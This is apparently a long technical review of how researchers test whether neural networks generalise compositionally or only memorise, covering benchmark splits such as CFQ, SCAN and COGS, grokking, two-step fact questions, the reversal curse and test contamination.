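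Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch, with about 96,000 CFQ examples in each training set. One was the universal transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

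These scores are now out of date. A general shortage of training examples can't explain the failure on the MCD splits, because the networks scored above 95% on CFQ's random split even with a tenth of the training data.

Keysers and colleagues also built splits with intermediate compound divergences, in steps of 0.1. Accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variance in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained 11% to 22%. This comparison somewhat favours divergence, because Keysers and colleagues deliberately varied it over its whole range, while length mostly changed as a side effect. Accuracy on the split by answer length was lower than that split's compound divergence would predict.

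Divergence also doesn't reliably predict how hard a particular split will be. CFQ's three MCD splits have almost the same divergence, but the networks scored 29% to 37% on the first and averaged 15% to 19% over all three, so they must have averaged roughly 10% on the other two. A tester should therefore make several splits with the same divergence and report the score on each.

The networks made similar errors on the first split, most often leaving out part of the question. For example, the best network ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" A model that does this can make a new question match a familiar pattern by dropping the parts that don't fit.

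### Holding out query templates

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler method, which needs no formula for divergence, for systems that translate questions into database queries. The tester replaces names in each query with placeholders, so that queries of the same form become one template, and then puts all questions that share a template on the same side of the split.

*Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Oren, Herzig and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with questions about rivers. "What length is the Ohio?" and "How long is the Ohio?" have the same query. If a random split puts one in training and the other in the test, a model only has to recognise the question and recall the template. With a template split, the model has to produce a template it has never seen.

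On four datasets of this kind, Oren and colleagues found that a standard network lost an average of 84.6% of its random-split accuracy when they switched to a template split. Their improvements, which included pretrained word representations and training the network to match question words with query words, reduced the loss to 62.2%. They also found that 20 of the 111 templates in DROP, a dataset of questions about history and American football, accounted for 90% of the examples, which makes memorising whole templates a good strategy. They therefore kept no more than 20 training examples of each template.

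A new template can still be easy if the model has seen all its pieces. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (*Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, 2022) fine-tuned four pretrained transformers on template splits of two datasets. The models averaged 94.6% on COVR, a set of artificial questions about pictures, but 54.2% on artificial questions from Overnight, which covers several subjects. Both datasets were split by the same method, so the method alone does not determine how hard a split is.

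### Which items a model will miss

Bogin and colleagues looked at individual questions instead of averages to find out what makes a question hard. Across five datasets, all four models they tested were right together or wrong together on 75% to 87% of the questions. If the models' errors had been independent, all four would have agreed on only 16% to 57%. The difficulty therefore lay mostly in the question and the training set, although the models were similar to each other (two sizes each of T5 and BART).

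Bogin and colleagues proposed that a question is hard if its answer contains a small structure that never occurs in training. They draw the answer as a tree. In `or(gt(...), exists(find(dog)))`, the symbol `or` is the parent of `gt` and `exists`, which are siblings. The smallest structures have two symbols, either a parent and its child or two neighbouring siblings. Larger ones have three or four.

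A missing structure matters less if training contains a similar one. Two structures count as similar if they differ in a single symbol and the two symbols tend to have the same neighbours. For example, if two symbols share all their parents in training but only half their children, their similarity is the average, 0.75. The predicted easiness of an answer is

easiness = min over its structures s of [ max over training structures t of similarity(s, t) ].

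Each structure thus gets the score of its closest match in training, and the whole answer gets the score of its least familiar structure.

This rule predicts failures well. Bogin and colleagues measured how well by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking of easy questions above hard ones. With the best structure size for each dataset, the AUC ranged from 78.4 to 93.3. Predictions from answer length were no better than guessing. In 76.5% of the errors that models made on COVR answers with a missing pair, the first wrong symbol was exactly where the model had to complete such a pair. On the other datasets, the figure was between 28% and 45%.

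The rule can also produce hard splits. Bogin and colleagues chose a parent–child pair, found all the similar pairs and held out every example that contained any of them. Accuracy fell to 19.7% on COVR and 8.4% on Overnight. When they kept half of the similar pairs in training, accuracy rose to 92.6% and 38.6%. Results varied widely between splits, but the increase is consistent with the SCAN experiments in which networks handled "jump" better after training with many other verbs.

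When testing for memorisation, it matters how small the missing pieces are. A model that succeeds on new templates as long as it has seen every pair of symbols, or a similar pair, could be stitching together very small fragments, and a high score on a template split does not rule this out. The tester should at least report accuracy separately for answers that contain an unseen pair and answers that don't.

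Bogin and colleagues also compared their rule with a version of compound divergence that uses the tree of the answer. Across 124 splits of COVR, the average easiness of the test questions correlated with accuracy at 0.79, compared with 0.36 for divergence. On 50 splits of Overnight, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.60. But the rule does not use the wording of the question, and it was less accurate when people had written the questions.

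### Measured gaps and linguistic gaps

Kim and Linzen instead chose each gap in COGS to match a generalisation that English speakers make. Evidence from experiments or child language supports many of these generalisations. For instance, children as young as 20 months can use a noun in a grammatical role in which they have not heard it.

One objection to MCD splits is that they follow no principled linguistic difference between training and test. The algorithm separates whichever compounds raise the divergence. If a model fails, its score does not show which generalisation it lacks, and the tester has no reason to think that a person would make all the generalisations the split requires. A low score on the "hedgehog" case in COGS can be interpreted directly, but if a model scores 18% on an MCD split, the tester has to analyse its errors to find out what went wrong.

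On the other hand, a hand-picked gap tests only what its designer thought of. Researchers can also tailor a network to a known gap, as they did for SCAN's "jump" split, without making it better at anything else. An MCD split makes such tailoring harder because it covers many combinations at once. A tester can combine the two approaches by choosing gaps for linguistic reasons and then calculating their compound divergence to see how much else changed. The calculation requires a record of how each example was built, which Keysers and colleagues found hard to obtain for datasets that people had reworded.

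### New combinations that do the same thing

A test sequence of operations can be new even if its overall effect already appeared in training. In SCAN, "walk twice", "walk and walk" and "walk after walk" all produce WALK WALK. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call two sequences composition equivalent if both give the same output for any given input. They argue that many positive results for models trained only on final answers may arise because test sequences are equivalent to training sequences.

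Their clearest evidence comes from six random lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with another. The model applies several tables in a given order, and two different orders almost never have the same overall effect. Small transformers trained only on the final output scored 0% on new sequences of two to six tables. Models trained to write down each intermediate result scored almost perfectly, so the training data contained enough information.

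Pruthi and colleagues then added an operation that does nothing and used it to pad every sequence to seven steps. On a random split, the models trained on final outputs now scored almost perfectly, because equivalent sequences appeared in both training and test. Two tables in a fixed order can occupy the seven positions in 21 ways, all with the same effect. If 80% of sequences go into training, about 17 of the 21 do, and the other four go into the test. The model has to learn to ignore the padding, a modest generalisation, but it never has to work out a new combination of tables. The addition table has a similar leak, since a model trained on 3 + 8 has already seen the answer to 8 + 3.

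In a second dataset, the operations include sorting a string, picking out its vowels and finding its most frequent letter. Many sequences of these operations give the same output for some inputs but not for others. Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least a minimum share of 1,000 random strings, and they varied that minimum. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on final outputs.

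| Minimum agreement | No test sequence has an equivalent in training | Every test sequence has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The last row shows the risk of removing too few duplicates. If sequences count as equivalent only when they agree on at least 95% of inputs, the model can still score 84% on a test that supposedly has no equivalents in training. The 1% threshold groups sequences too loosely. It joins them into chains, so two members of the same group may never agree with each other. The experiment with lookup tables does not have this problem.

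A larger model behaved similarly on real programs. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, to predict the output of code from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Training on some implementations of a function substantially raised accuracy on its other implementations, but hardly raised accuracy on functions missing from training. They could not control length or structure in this dataset, so other causes may have contributed.

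They propose defining "unseen" by what a sequence does instead of how it is written. For SCAN, a tester can group commands by their answers and check how many test answers already occur in training. CFQ has 228,149 different queries for its 239,357 questions, so questions that share a query are fairly rare.

The same experiments revealed a second influence, which Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage. It concerns how often each operation occurs at each position, and next to each other operation, in training and in the test. They measure the difference at each position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

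D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

Here p is an operation's share of that position in training, and q is its share in the test. If two operations have shares of 90% and 10% in training and the reverse in the test, D is about 1.76. Unlike compound divergence, which has an upper limit, D grows without bound as p approaches zero for an operation used in the test.

Accuracy fell steadily as this divergence rose, even for models that wrote down intermediate results. Atom divergence would not detect the change in positions, because it measures only how often each part occurs. The change is a flaw in a test of new sequences, which should keep the positions balanced, but a test of Hadley's strong systematicity has to put some words in new positions.

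### Distance in form and distance in behaviour

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured both kinds of novelty on a set of programs small enough to list. They generated about seven million arithmetic programs, each applying at most six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root, to one number. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that fitted them.

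Each program has a position in a syntactic space, based on the small subtrees in its code, and a position in a semantic space, based on the shape of its graph. Two programs can therefore be close in one space and far apart in the other. In each space, Voigt and colleagues trained on programs from the 80% nearest the centre, then tested on other programs from that region and on programs from the outer 20%.

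For new behaviour, accuracy on the first attempt was 13.1% in both regions. For new syntax, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%. Voigt and colleagues describe this 5.8-percentage-point difference as a drop of over 30%, which is a relative figure. The models handled unfamiliar functions as well as familiar ones if the code expressing them looked familiar.

The comparison does not rule out that programs in the outer syntactic region are harder for any model, for example because they are longer. Training another model on both regions and testing it on the outer one would help to check this. Voigt and colleagues also kept differently written programs that compute the same function and accepted any program that gives the right outputs, so a model could solve an outer test item by writing an equivalent program from the inner region. If this happened often, the 13.0% overstates how well the model writes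 new structures.

The paper also compares three ways of choosing training data. A model trained on data spread evenly over behaviours scored 30.5% on a test set of the same kind but only about 10% on the two others. A model trained on data spread over both behaviour and code scored about 19% on all three. A tester who reported only the first model's best score would have ranked it above the second, although it was much less consistent.

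When the test and training distributions differed, the programs the models solved were on average closer to a training program than the ones they missed. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models retrieve and blend familiar programs instead of composing new ones from first principles. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but unusual programs may also be harder for a model that uses a rule.

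### Language models on the three benchmarks in 2026

Fu and Liu (2026) report recent scores on SCAN, COGS and CFQ in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They first fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to reproduce the reference answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and training favours those with above-average rewards. One version rewarded only exact matches, while the other gave partial credit for the right parts and the right arrangement. The table gives the better score of the two versions and includes a template split of GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography.

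| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, first MCD split | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| CFQ, second MCD split | 74.9% | 76.4% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| CFQ, third MCD split | 77.4% | 83.4% | 73.7% | 76.5% |
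| GeoQuery, templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 77.9% |

The largest improvement since the original experiments is on CFQ, where networks trained from scratch averaged below 20%. It is hard to say how much of this comes from better generalisation. Compound divergence compares the test set with CFQ's own training set, but the newer models had already learned from a vast amount of other text, which may have included database queries or even CFQ itself, so a combination that is new relative to the training set may not be new to the model.

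Scores on SCAN's length split have changed little since 2018, when Lake and Baroni's best network reached 20.8%. On "turn left", both language models scored below the 90.3% that Lake and Baroni's best small network reached, so size and pretraining do not guarantee an advantage even on an easy split.

The COGS scores are harder to interpret because it is unclear which test set Fu and Liu used. They list 3,000 test sentences, which is the size of the in-distribution test set, while the full generalisation set has 21,000. But scores in the low eighties are more typical of the generalisation set. A model can reach that level on the generalisation set without solving any structural case, and Fu and Liu give only one overall figure, so readers can't tell whether any structural cases were solved.

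Reinforcement learning seems to have helped the models choose among answers they could already produce. On CFQ's third MCD split, it raised first-attempt accuracy from 77.9% to as much as 83.4%. With ten attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 83.3% and the reinforced ones at most 83.6%. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also contained more three-token sequences that were common in training, as one would expect if they relied on stored fragments.

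Fu and Liu report no scores for prompted frontier models. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for comparison, but tests it on tasks with very long texts instead of these benchmarks. The paper's main experiments train a smaller model inside a harness, a program that manages what the model reads and which tools it can use. One harness lets the model write code that divides a long text and passes the pieces to further model calls. After training on short tasks, this system did better than the model alone on tasks 2 to 64 times as long.

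Novelty is harder to measure in such systems, because a task can be new as a whole while every piece the model receives is familiar. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the overlap in words and symbols between the system's step-by-step records from training and testing. For two harnesses, tasks with similar records in training and testing also earned similar rewards. A third harness did much worse on some of the longer tasks, because strategies such as writing out long lists by hand worked only on short texts.

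## Holding out facts that follow from other facts

A tester can hold out facts as well as sentences. The training data state some facts, and the tester asks the model for another that follows from them. If a model has learned that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth works for the post office, it has enough information to name the employer of Ann's mother, even if no training item states it. Researchers have used four main designs.

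| Design | Training includes | The test asks for | A lookup table would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in a table | Most entries of a family tree or an arithmetic table | The missing entries | Nothing |
| Two-step question | Ann's mother is Beth; Beth works for the post office | The employer of Ann's mother | Nothing |
| Reversed statement | Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film | The film's director | Nothing, if it lists facts only by name |
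| Scattered examples | Distances from an unnamed city to other cities | The name of the city | Only distances |

### Family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The network received a person and one of twelve relations and had to name the relative. For "Colin" and "father", the answer was "James". Each tree gave 52 questions, and Hinton held out four of the 104 from training. According to *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), the network got three of the four right in one run and all four in another.

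A lookup table has no entry for the four held-out questions, but the other 100 contain strong clues to the answers. If the test asks for James's wife and the four questions were left out at random, the probability that training includes the reverse question, "Who is Victoria's husband?", is 100/103, or 97%. The same is true of the matching question about the other family. A model that uses either clue has learned something general, such as that "husband" and "wife" are opposites, but it may not have learned that a father's wife is a mother.

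Four questions are also too few to rule out lucky guesses. The network had learned to separate the two families, the generations and the branches of each family. A model that could work out only the family, generation and sex of the right answer would have at most three people to choose from. It would guess right at least a third of the time, and it would get three or more of the four questions right at least 11% of the time.

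Later tests used larger family trees. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) describes five computer-generated families of 23 people, with 17 relations. The facts about mothers, fathers, sons and daughters determine the other 13 relations. A tester can therefore give a model all 17 relations for some families and only those four for another, then ask for that family's other 13. The model can't identify someone's uncle by reversing a fact about a nephew or niece, because those facts are missing too.

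The test should ask for a name instead of a yes or no. Each family has 23 × 23 × 17 = 8,993 possible facts, most of them false. Of the 529 about fathers, at most 23 are true, so a model that always answered "no" would be right on at least 95% of them.

Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, reported that their method generalised better on family relationships than any previously published method. Sutskever and Hinton, in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, later applied a single method to family trees and modular arithmetic. Their system treats the link between 2 and 5 ("add 3") as the same kind of fact as the link between Christopher and Penelope ("has wife"), so the same test design suits both domains.

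### Operation tables and delayed generalisation

A network can take far longer to learn the rule behind an arithmetic table than to memorise the training entries. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, where x / y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network was nearly perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half for 100,000 steps, but was nearly perfect on it after about a million. They called this late improvement grokking.

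Guessing would score about 1% on this table. Division has no mirror cells like those in the addition table, but some of its answers still follow from others. A model that has seen 12 / 3 = 4 can infer that 12 / 4 = 3. With half the table in training, a model using only this inference would score about 50%. The network's final score was well above that.

A tester who stopped after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The delay also depends on the amount of training data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% of the table from the training set lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make the median time five to eight times as long. The networks that never learned x³ + xy² + y were trained for only 100,000 steps, so they might have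 succeeded later.

A late jump in the test score is no better evidence of a learned rule than an early rise. Power and colleagues did the division run without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, to show how late generalisation can begin. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the weights. They produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in tasks like these tables. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. Because generalisation can come late, a tester should keep training well after the training score is perfect and report the test score at several points.

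### When copying starts after the rule

Longer training can also turn a model that follows a rule into one that copies its training examples. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained models to generate pictures of 36 black or white cells. The cells were divided into groups of equal size, and every group had to contain an even number of black cells (a parity rule). The models saw only valid pictures and had to produce more of them.

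A model that coloured cells at random would satisfy the rule for groups of six in one picture out of 64, but a model that copied its training pictures would always satisfy it. Wang, Finn and Liu therefore checked whether each generated picture was valid and whether it was in the training set. They counted the rule as learned once over 90% of the pictures were valid, and copying as started once over 10% were training pictures.

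Most of their models were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages. With 4,096 training pictures, these models learned the rule after roughly 1,000 training steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. The number of training pictures made little difference to these times, but it largely determined when copying began, which was after about 35 × N^1.14 steps for N pictures, whatever the rule. The table applies this formula to groups of six.

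| Training pictures | Copying starts, by the formula | Did the model learn the rule for groups of six? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 steps | No |
| 2,048 | 210,000 steps | No |
| 4,096 | 460,000 steps | Yes, but not reliably |
| 8,192 | 1.0 million steps | Yes |
| 16,384 | 2.2 million steps, after training had ended | Yes |

The model began copying the smaller training sets before it could learn the rule. Transformers that wrote the picture one cell at a time, as GPT models write text, went through the same two stages much faster. By a similar formula, they started copying 4,096 pictures after about 6,700 steps.

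However, a valid new picture is weak evidence that a model has learned parity. A group of six cells has only 32 valid patterns, and 4,096 pictures contain 24,576 groups, so each pattern appears in training hundreds of times. A model that stored the 32 patterns and combined them in new ways would get a perfect score. Wang, Finn and Liu found little novelty within groups and attributed the new pictures mainly to recombining memorised ones.

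For groups of up to 12 cells, their count was almost bound to come out as it did, because training contains nearly every valid pattern. Groups of 18 would make a better test. They have 131,072 valid patterns, and 4,096 pictures can contain at most 6% of them, so a model that reliably produced new valid groups would have to be using the rule. But none of the diffusion models learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps.

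### Two-step questions

In a two-step question, the answer from one fact is the starting point for the next. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, such as "Ann's mother is Beth" but with arbitrary symbols in place of the words. They divided the 40,000 facts at random into a large group (95%) and a small group (5%). The training data included all the facts and many two-step questions built from facts in the large group. The model had to give the final answer without writing down the entity that links the two facts.

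| Test question combines | In training, these facts appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts from the large group, in a new pair | Alone and inside other two-step items | At most 9.2% when the training score reached 99%; almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps |
| Two facts from the small group | Only alone | No sign of success after 2 million steps |

A lookup table contains neither kind of question, and a random guess would be right once in 2,000 tries. The first result therefore shows that the network had learned to combine facts, but only facts it had already practised combining. Training contained 7.2 two-step items for each fact in the large group, so a typical fact appeared about seven times as the first step and about seven times as the second.

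The network generalised sooner when training included more two-step items per fact, but adding entities at the same ratio made no difference. With 18 items per fact, the network scored 96.7% on new pairs before it had finished learning the training set. But each fact can be followed by only about 19 others from the large group, so training then included about 95% of all possible pairs. A high score on the few remaining pairs is therefore weaker evidence that the network learned the rule.

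Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal states to find out why it failed the second test. The lower layers found the entity in the middle, and the upper layers used it to find the answer. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact that served as a second step, but nothing in training led them to store facts that appeared only on their own. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the upper and lower layers shared weights, the network began to succeed on the small group, though slowly. On a task that compares two entities, where the network can look up both facts at the same time, an ordinary transformer also succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own.

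An ordinary transformer, then, has to learn a fact almost separately for use as a second step, so training must include the fact in that position. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, did this without adding any two-step items. They repeated each single fact with a blank symbol in front, so that "Beth, employer" stood in the same positions as the second step of a longer question. Their main experiments used a smaller set of 200 entities with 20 facts each.

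| Facts repeated with the blank | Two-step items from the large group in training | Result on pairs from the small group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Close to 0% |
| All, from both groups | Yes | Full accuracy, after a delay |
| Only the small group | Yes | Failure |
| All of the large group, part of the small group | Yes | Partial success |
| All, from both groups | No | Failure, on the large group as well |

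The third row rules out the explanation that the small group only needed practice in the right position. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the large group's facts also have to appear in the new format because those facts connect the format with the two-step items. On the original set of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose but did not reach 100% in the time available, and partial repetition did not help. So the training data partly caused the failure found in 2024, at least for small sets of facts. The repeated facts work like the exposure examples in COGS.

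A correct answer still doesn't prove that a model took two steps. Venuto and Venuto describe a study by Lin, Chen and Xu in which a network answered two-step questions after training on single facts and on extra items that linked each middle entity to itself. Lin and colleagues attributed this to a direct link from the first entity to the answer. The method worked in simple settings where the second step had one possible relation, but a version of it scored zero when Venuto and Venuto tried it on their own task.

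### Guessing without the second step

Two-step questions about real people often leak their answers. Suppose a test asks which country various people's mothers were born in, and the answer is the United States 40% of the time. A model that always gives this answer scores 40% without identifying a single mother. If another model guesses in this way whenever it can't work out the answer, and it works out a share p of the questions, its score is

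p + 0.4 × (1 − p).

A score of 55% then means that the model worked out only 25% of the answers.

Balancing the answers lowers the score a model can get by guessing. If 20 countries are each the answer equally often, guessing scores 5%. The answers also need to be balanced within each type of question. Suppose half the questions are about mothers and half are about employers, and every answer is either France or Japan. If the answer is France for 80% of the questions about mothers and Japan for 80% of those about employers, each country is the answer half the time overall, but a model could still score 80% by guessing from the type of question.

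Names can also leak the answer, because a model can guess that Giulia's mother was born in Italy without having learned who her mother is. A real person's biography may also state the answer directly, so the model can recall it without inferring it. Invented entities with arbitrary names solve both problems, as long as the tester assigns their facts at random. To check for leaks, the tester can replace the name with "someone" and ask again. Any score above chance on these questions comes from the wording.

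In the comparison task that Wang and colleagues used, each entity has a random value from 1 to 20 for an attribute such as age, and the model has to say whether one entity's value is lower than, equal to or higher than another's. Although the test is balanced, a model that recalls only the first value can do better than chance by answering "lower" if that value is 10 or less and "higher" otherwise.

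| Choice of test pairs | Always giving the same answer | Recalling only one value |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Equal numbers of the three answers | 33.3% | 51% |
| First value from 2 to 19, second value equal or one away, all equally common | 33.3% | at most 37% |

For a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues chose questions so that each of the three answers was equally common. Their trained network scored 99.3%, far above either floor. They also tested two language models of the time, with the facts included in the prompt. The best result was 37.3%, from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When that model wrote out its reasoning, it often concluded that the answer could not be determined, and its score fell to 12% or less. Most of the written explanations that led to a correct answer contained invented facts or errors of logic.

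### Reversed statements

The reversal test needs only one fact per question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. Every description fitted only one person, which matters because "Ann is a doctor" does not imply that any given doctor is Ann.

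| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The questions in the same order are the control. They show that the model had stored the facts and could handle new wordings, so the zeros can't be due to missing facts or unfamiliar wording. The 50.0% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name.

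A model that scores zero may still have learned something, since the correct name could have become more likely without becoming the model's first choice. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, and found no detectable difference. This comparison works because the invented names contain no clues to the right answer. GPT-4 wrote both the names and the descriptions, but *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that pairing them at random kept them from conflicting or overlapping with the model's original training text.

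Berglund and colleagues also included a third set of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as evidence that such statements can be reversed. Neither this nor a dataset more than ten times as large helped. But the models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure lay in how they stored facts during training.

Berglund and colleagues' evidence from real people is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Its training text may contain far fewer sentences that start with the parent than with the celebrity. They call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they did not know what that text contained.

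Later researchers found ways to raise the reversed score. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a language model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on one of the reversed tasks, while Llama, which is trained to predict the next word, scored 0%. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and also got much better results on reversal tasks.

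These methods make a model more useful, but they also change what the test measures. A backwards copy of the sentence about Daphne Barrington puts the film before her name, so the model trains on the order that the test was meant to hold out. Training the model to fill in a missing name from the words after it has the same effect. Swapping fragments to create extra training data spoils SCAN's "jump" split in a similar way.

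Even without such training, a high score would be only modest evidence of a rule, because someone with a two-column table of names and descriptions could answer both questions by searching one column or the other. So the test is better at showing that a model stores facts in only one direction than at showing that it reasons about them.

### A rule inferred from scattered examples

In the last design, no single training item contains the answer or a step towards it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 training items for each. A lookup table could return the stored distances but not the name of the city. When asked directly, with no chance to write out its reasoning, the model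 named the right city 56% of the time on average, although no training item required a name.

Treutlein and colleagues left out known cities less than 2,000 km from the unknown city, because a very short distance would almost reveal the answer. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had already memorised.

Another of their tasks shows why the choice of test question matters. They trained the model on the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, each with a random name. The inputs were whole numbers from −99 to 98, and each input-output pair appeared about 13 times per function. A question such as "What is the output for 19?" would therefore test only memory. To test whether the model had learned the rule, they asked it to write down the function's definition, find the input for a given output or combine two functions.

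A model might answer "x + 14" to some of these questions because it is a common kind of function. Treutlein and colleagues measured this by asking about the other functions and counting how often the model gave the same definition. A model that always names one of the 19 functions but cannot tell them apart would score 1/19, or about 5%. The model did much better than this on most of the simple functions and could also define uncommon ones such as x + 883. When it had to apply one function after another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though fine-tuning had included examples of this task with other functions.

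Some rules required evidence from many items. In one task, a model was fine-tuned on single tosses of a biased coin and then had to estimate how often the coin landed heads. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 tosses. The estimates were not very accurate in absolute terms, but for 22 of 24 fine-tuned models, Treutlein and colleagues could use the model's probabilities to identify the coin it was trained on.

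A model could store all the examples and work out the rule only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues consider this unlikely, because GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, when asked for an immediate answer, than after fine-tuning. This evidence is only suggestive, since fine-tuning used thousands of examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups Treutlein and colleagues' result with a later finding that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to display.

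The model could also find a function's input from its output, although it had seen only inputs followed by outputs. This seems to conflict with the reversal test. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model identified the function and then used what it already knew about inverting functions, which wouldn't work for an arbitrary link between a name and a description. A tester could check this by adding a function whose outputs are a random rearrangement of its inputs. If, after equal practice with both, the model can invert x + 14 but not the random function, it is probably using the rule rather than stored pairs.

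## Testing models whose training data are unknown

All the splits described so far depend on knowing the training data. A tester can be sure that "jump twice" is new to a network because a program generated every training command and "jump twice" is not among them. Most language model developers train on much of the public web and seldom publish exactly what they used, so an outside tester can't guarantee that any question was held out of training.

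Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. When the training text is public, a tester can search it for matching words, but this misses paraphrases, translations and solutions to the same problem with different numbers. Writing new questions helps only until someone publishes them, and a new question may closely resemble an old one.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* what contamination can look like to testers who cannot see the training data. Their test problem gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. They published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved it almost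 every time, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a version with both Alice and Bob that they had not yet published.

To test whether leaked copies could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy on the original rose from nearly zero to nearly 100% on most versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but still did poorly when the problem included both Alice and Bob. These results match Claude's, which makes contamination a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it. A month leaves little time for a problem to enter the training data, and Claude could have learned the simpler version from similar riddles.

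### Two edits with opposite predictions

A tester can assume that the model has seen a question and change it, rather than try to keep it out of training. The changed copy is called a paired variant. Some edits change the meaning, and with it the answer, but keep most of the wording. A model that recalls the original will repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons will change its answer. Other edits change the wording but keep the meaning. A model that reasons will then keep its answer, while one that recalls the original may fail because the question no longer matches what it memorised.

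In a well-known puzzle, an ant stands at each corner of a triangle. Each ant chooses a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the solver must find the probability that two ants will collide. With two possible directions for each of the three ants, there are eight equally likely patterns. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, so the probability of a collision is 6/8, or 3/4.

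The tester can change the meaning by stating that every ant walks clockwise. The tester can change only the wording by putting three trains at the three stations of a circular single-track line. Each driver tosses a coin to choose a direction, all the trains travel at the same speed, and the question is how likely two trains are to meet head-on.

| Version | Correct answer | Answer from recall | Answer from reasoning |
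|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Every ant walks clockwise | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Trains on a circular line | 3/4 | 3/4 if the model recognises the puzzle, otherwise a guess | 3/4 |
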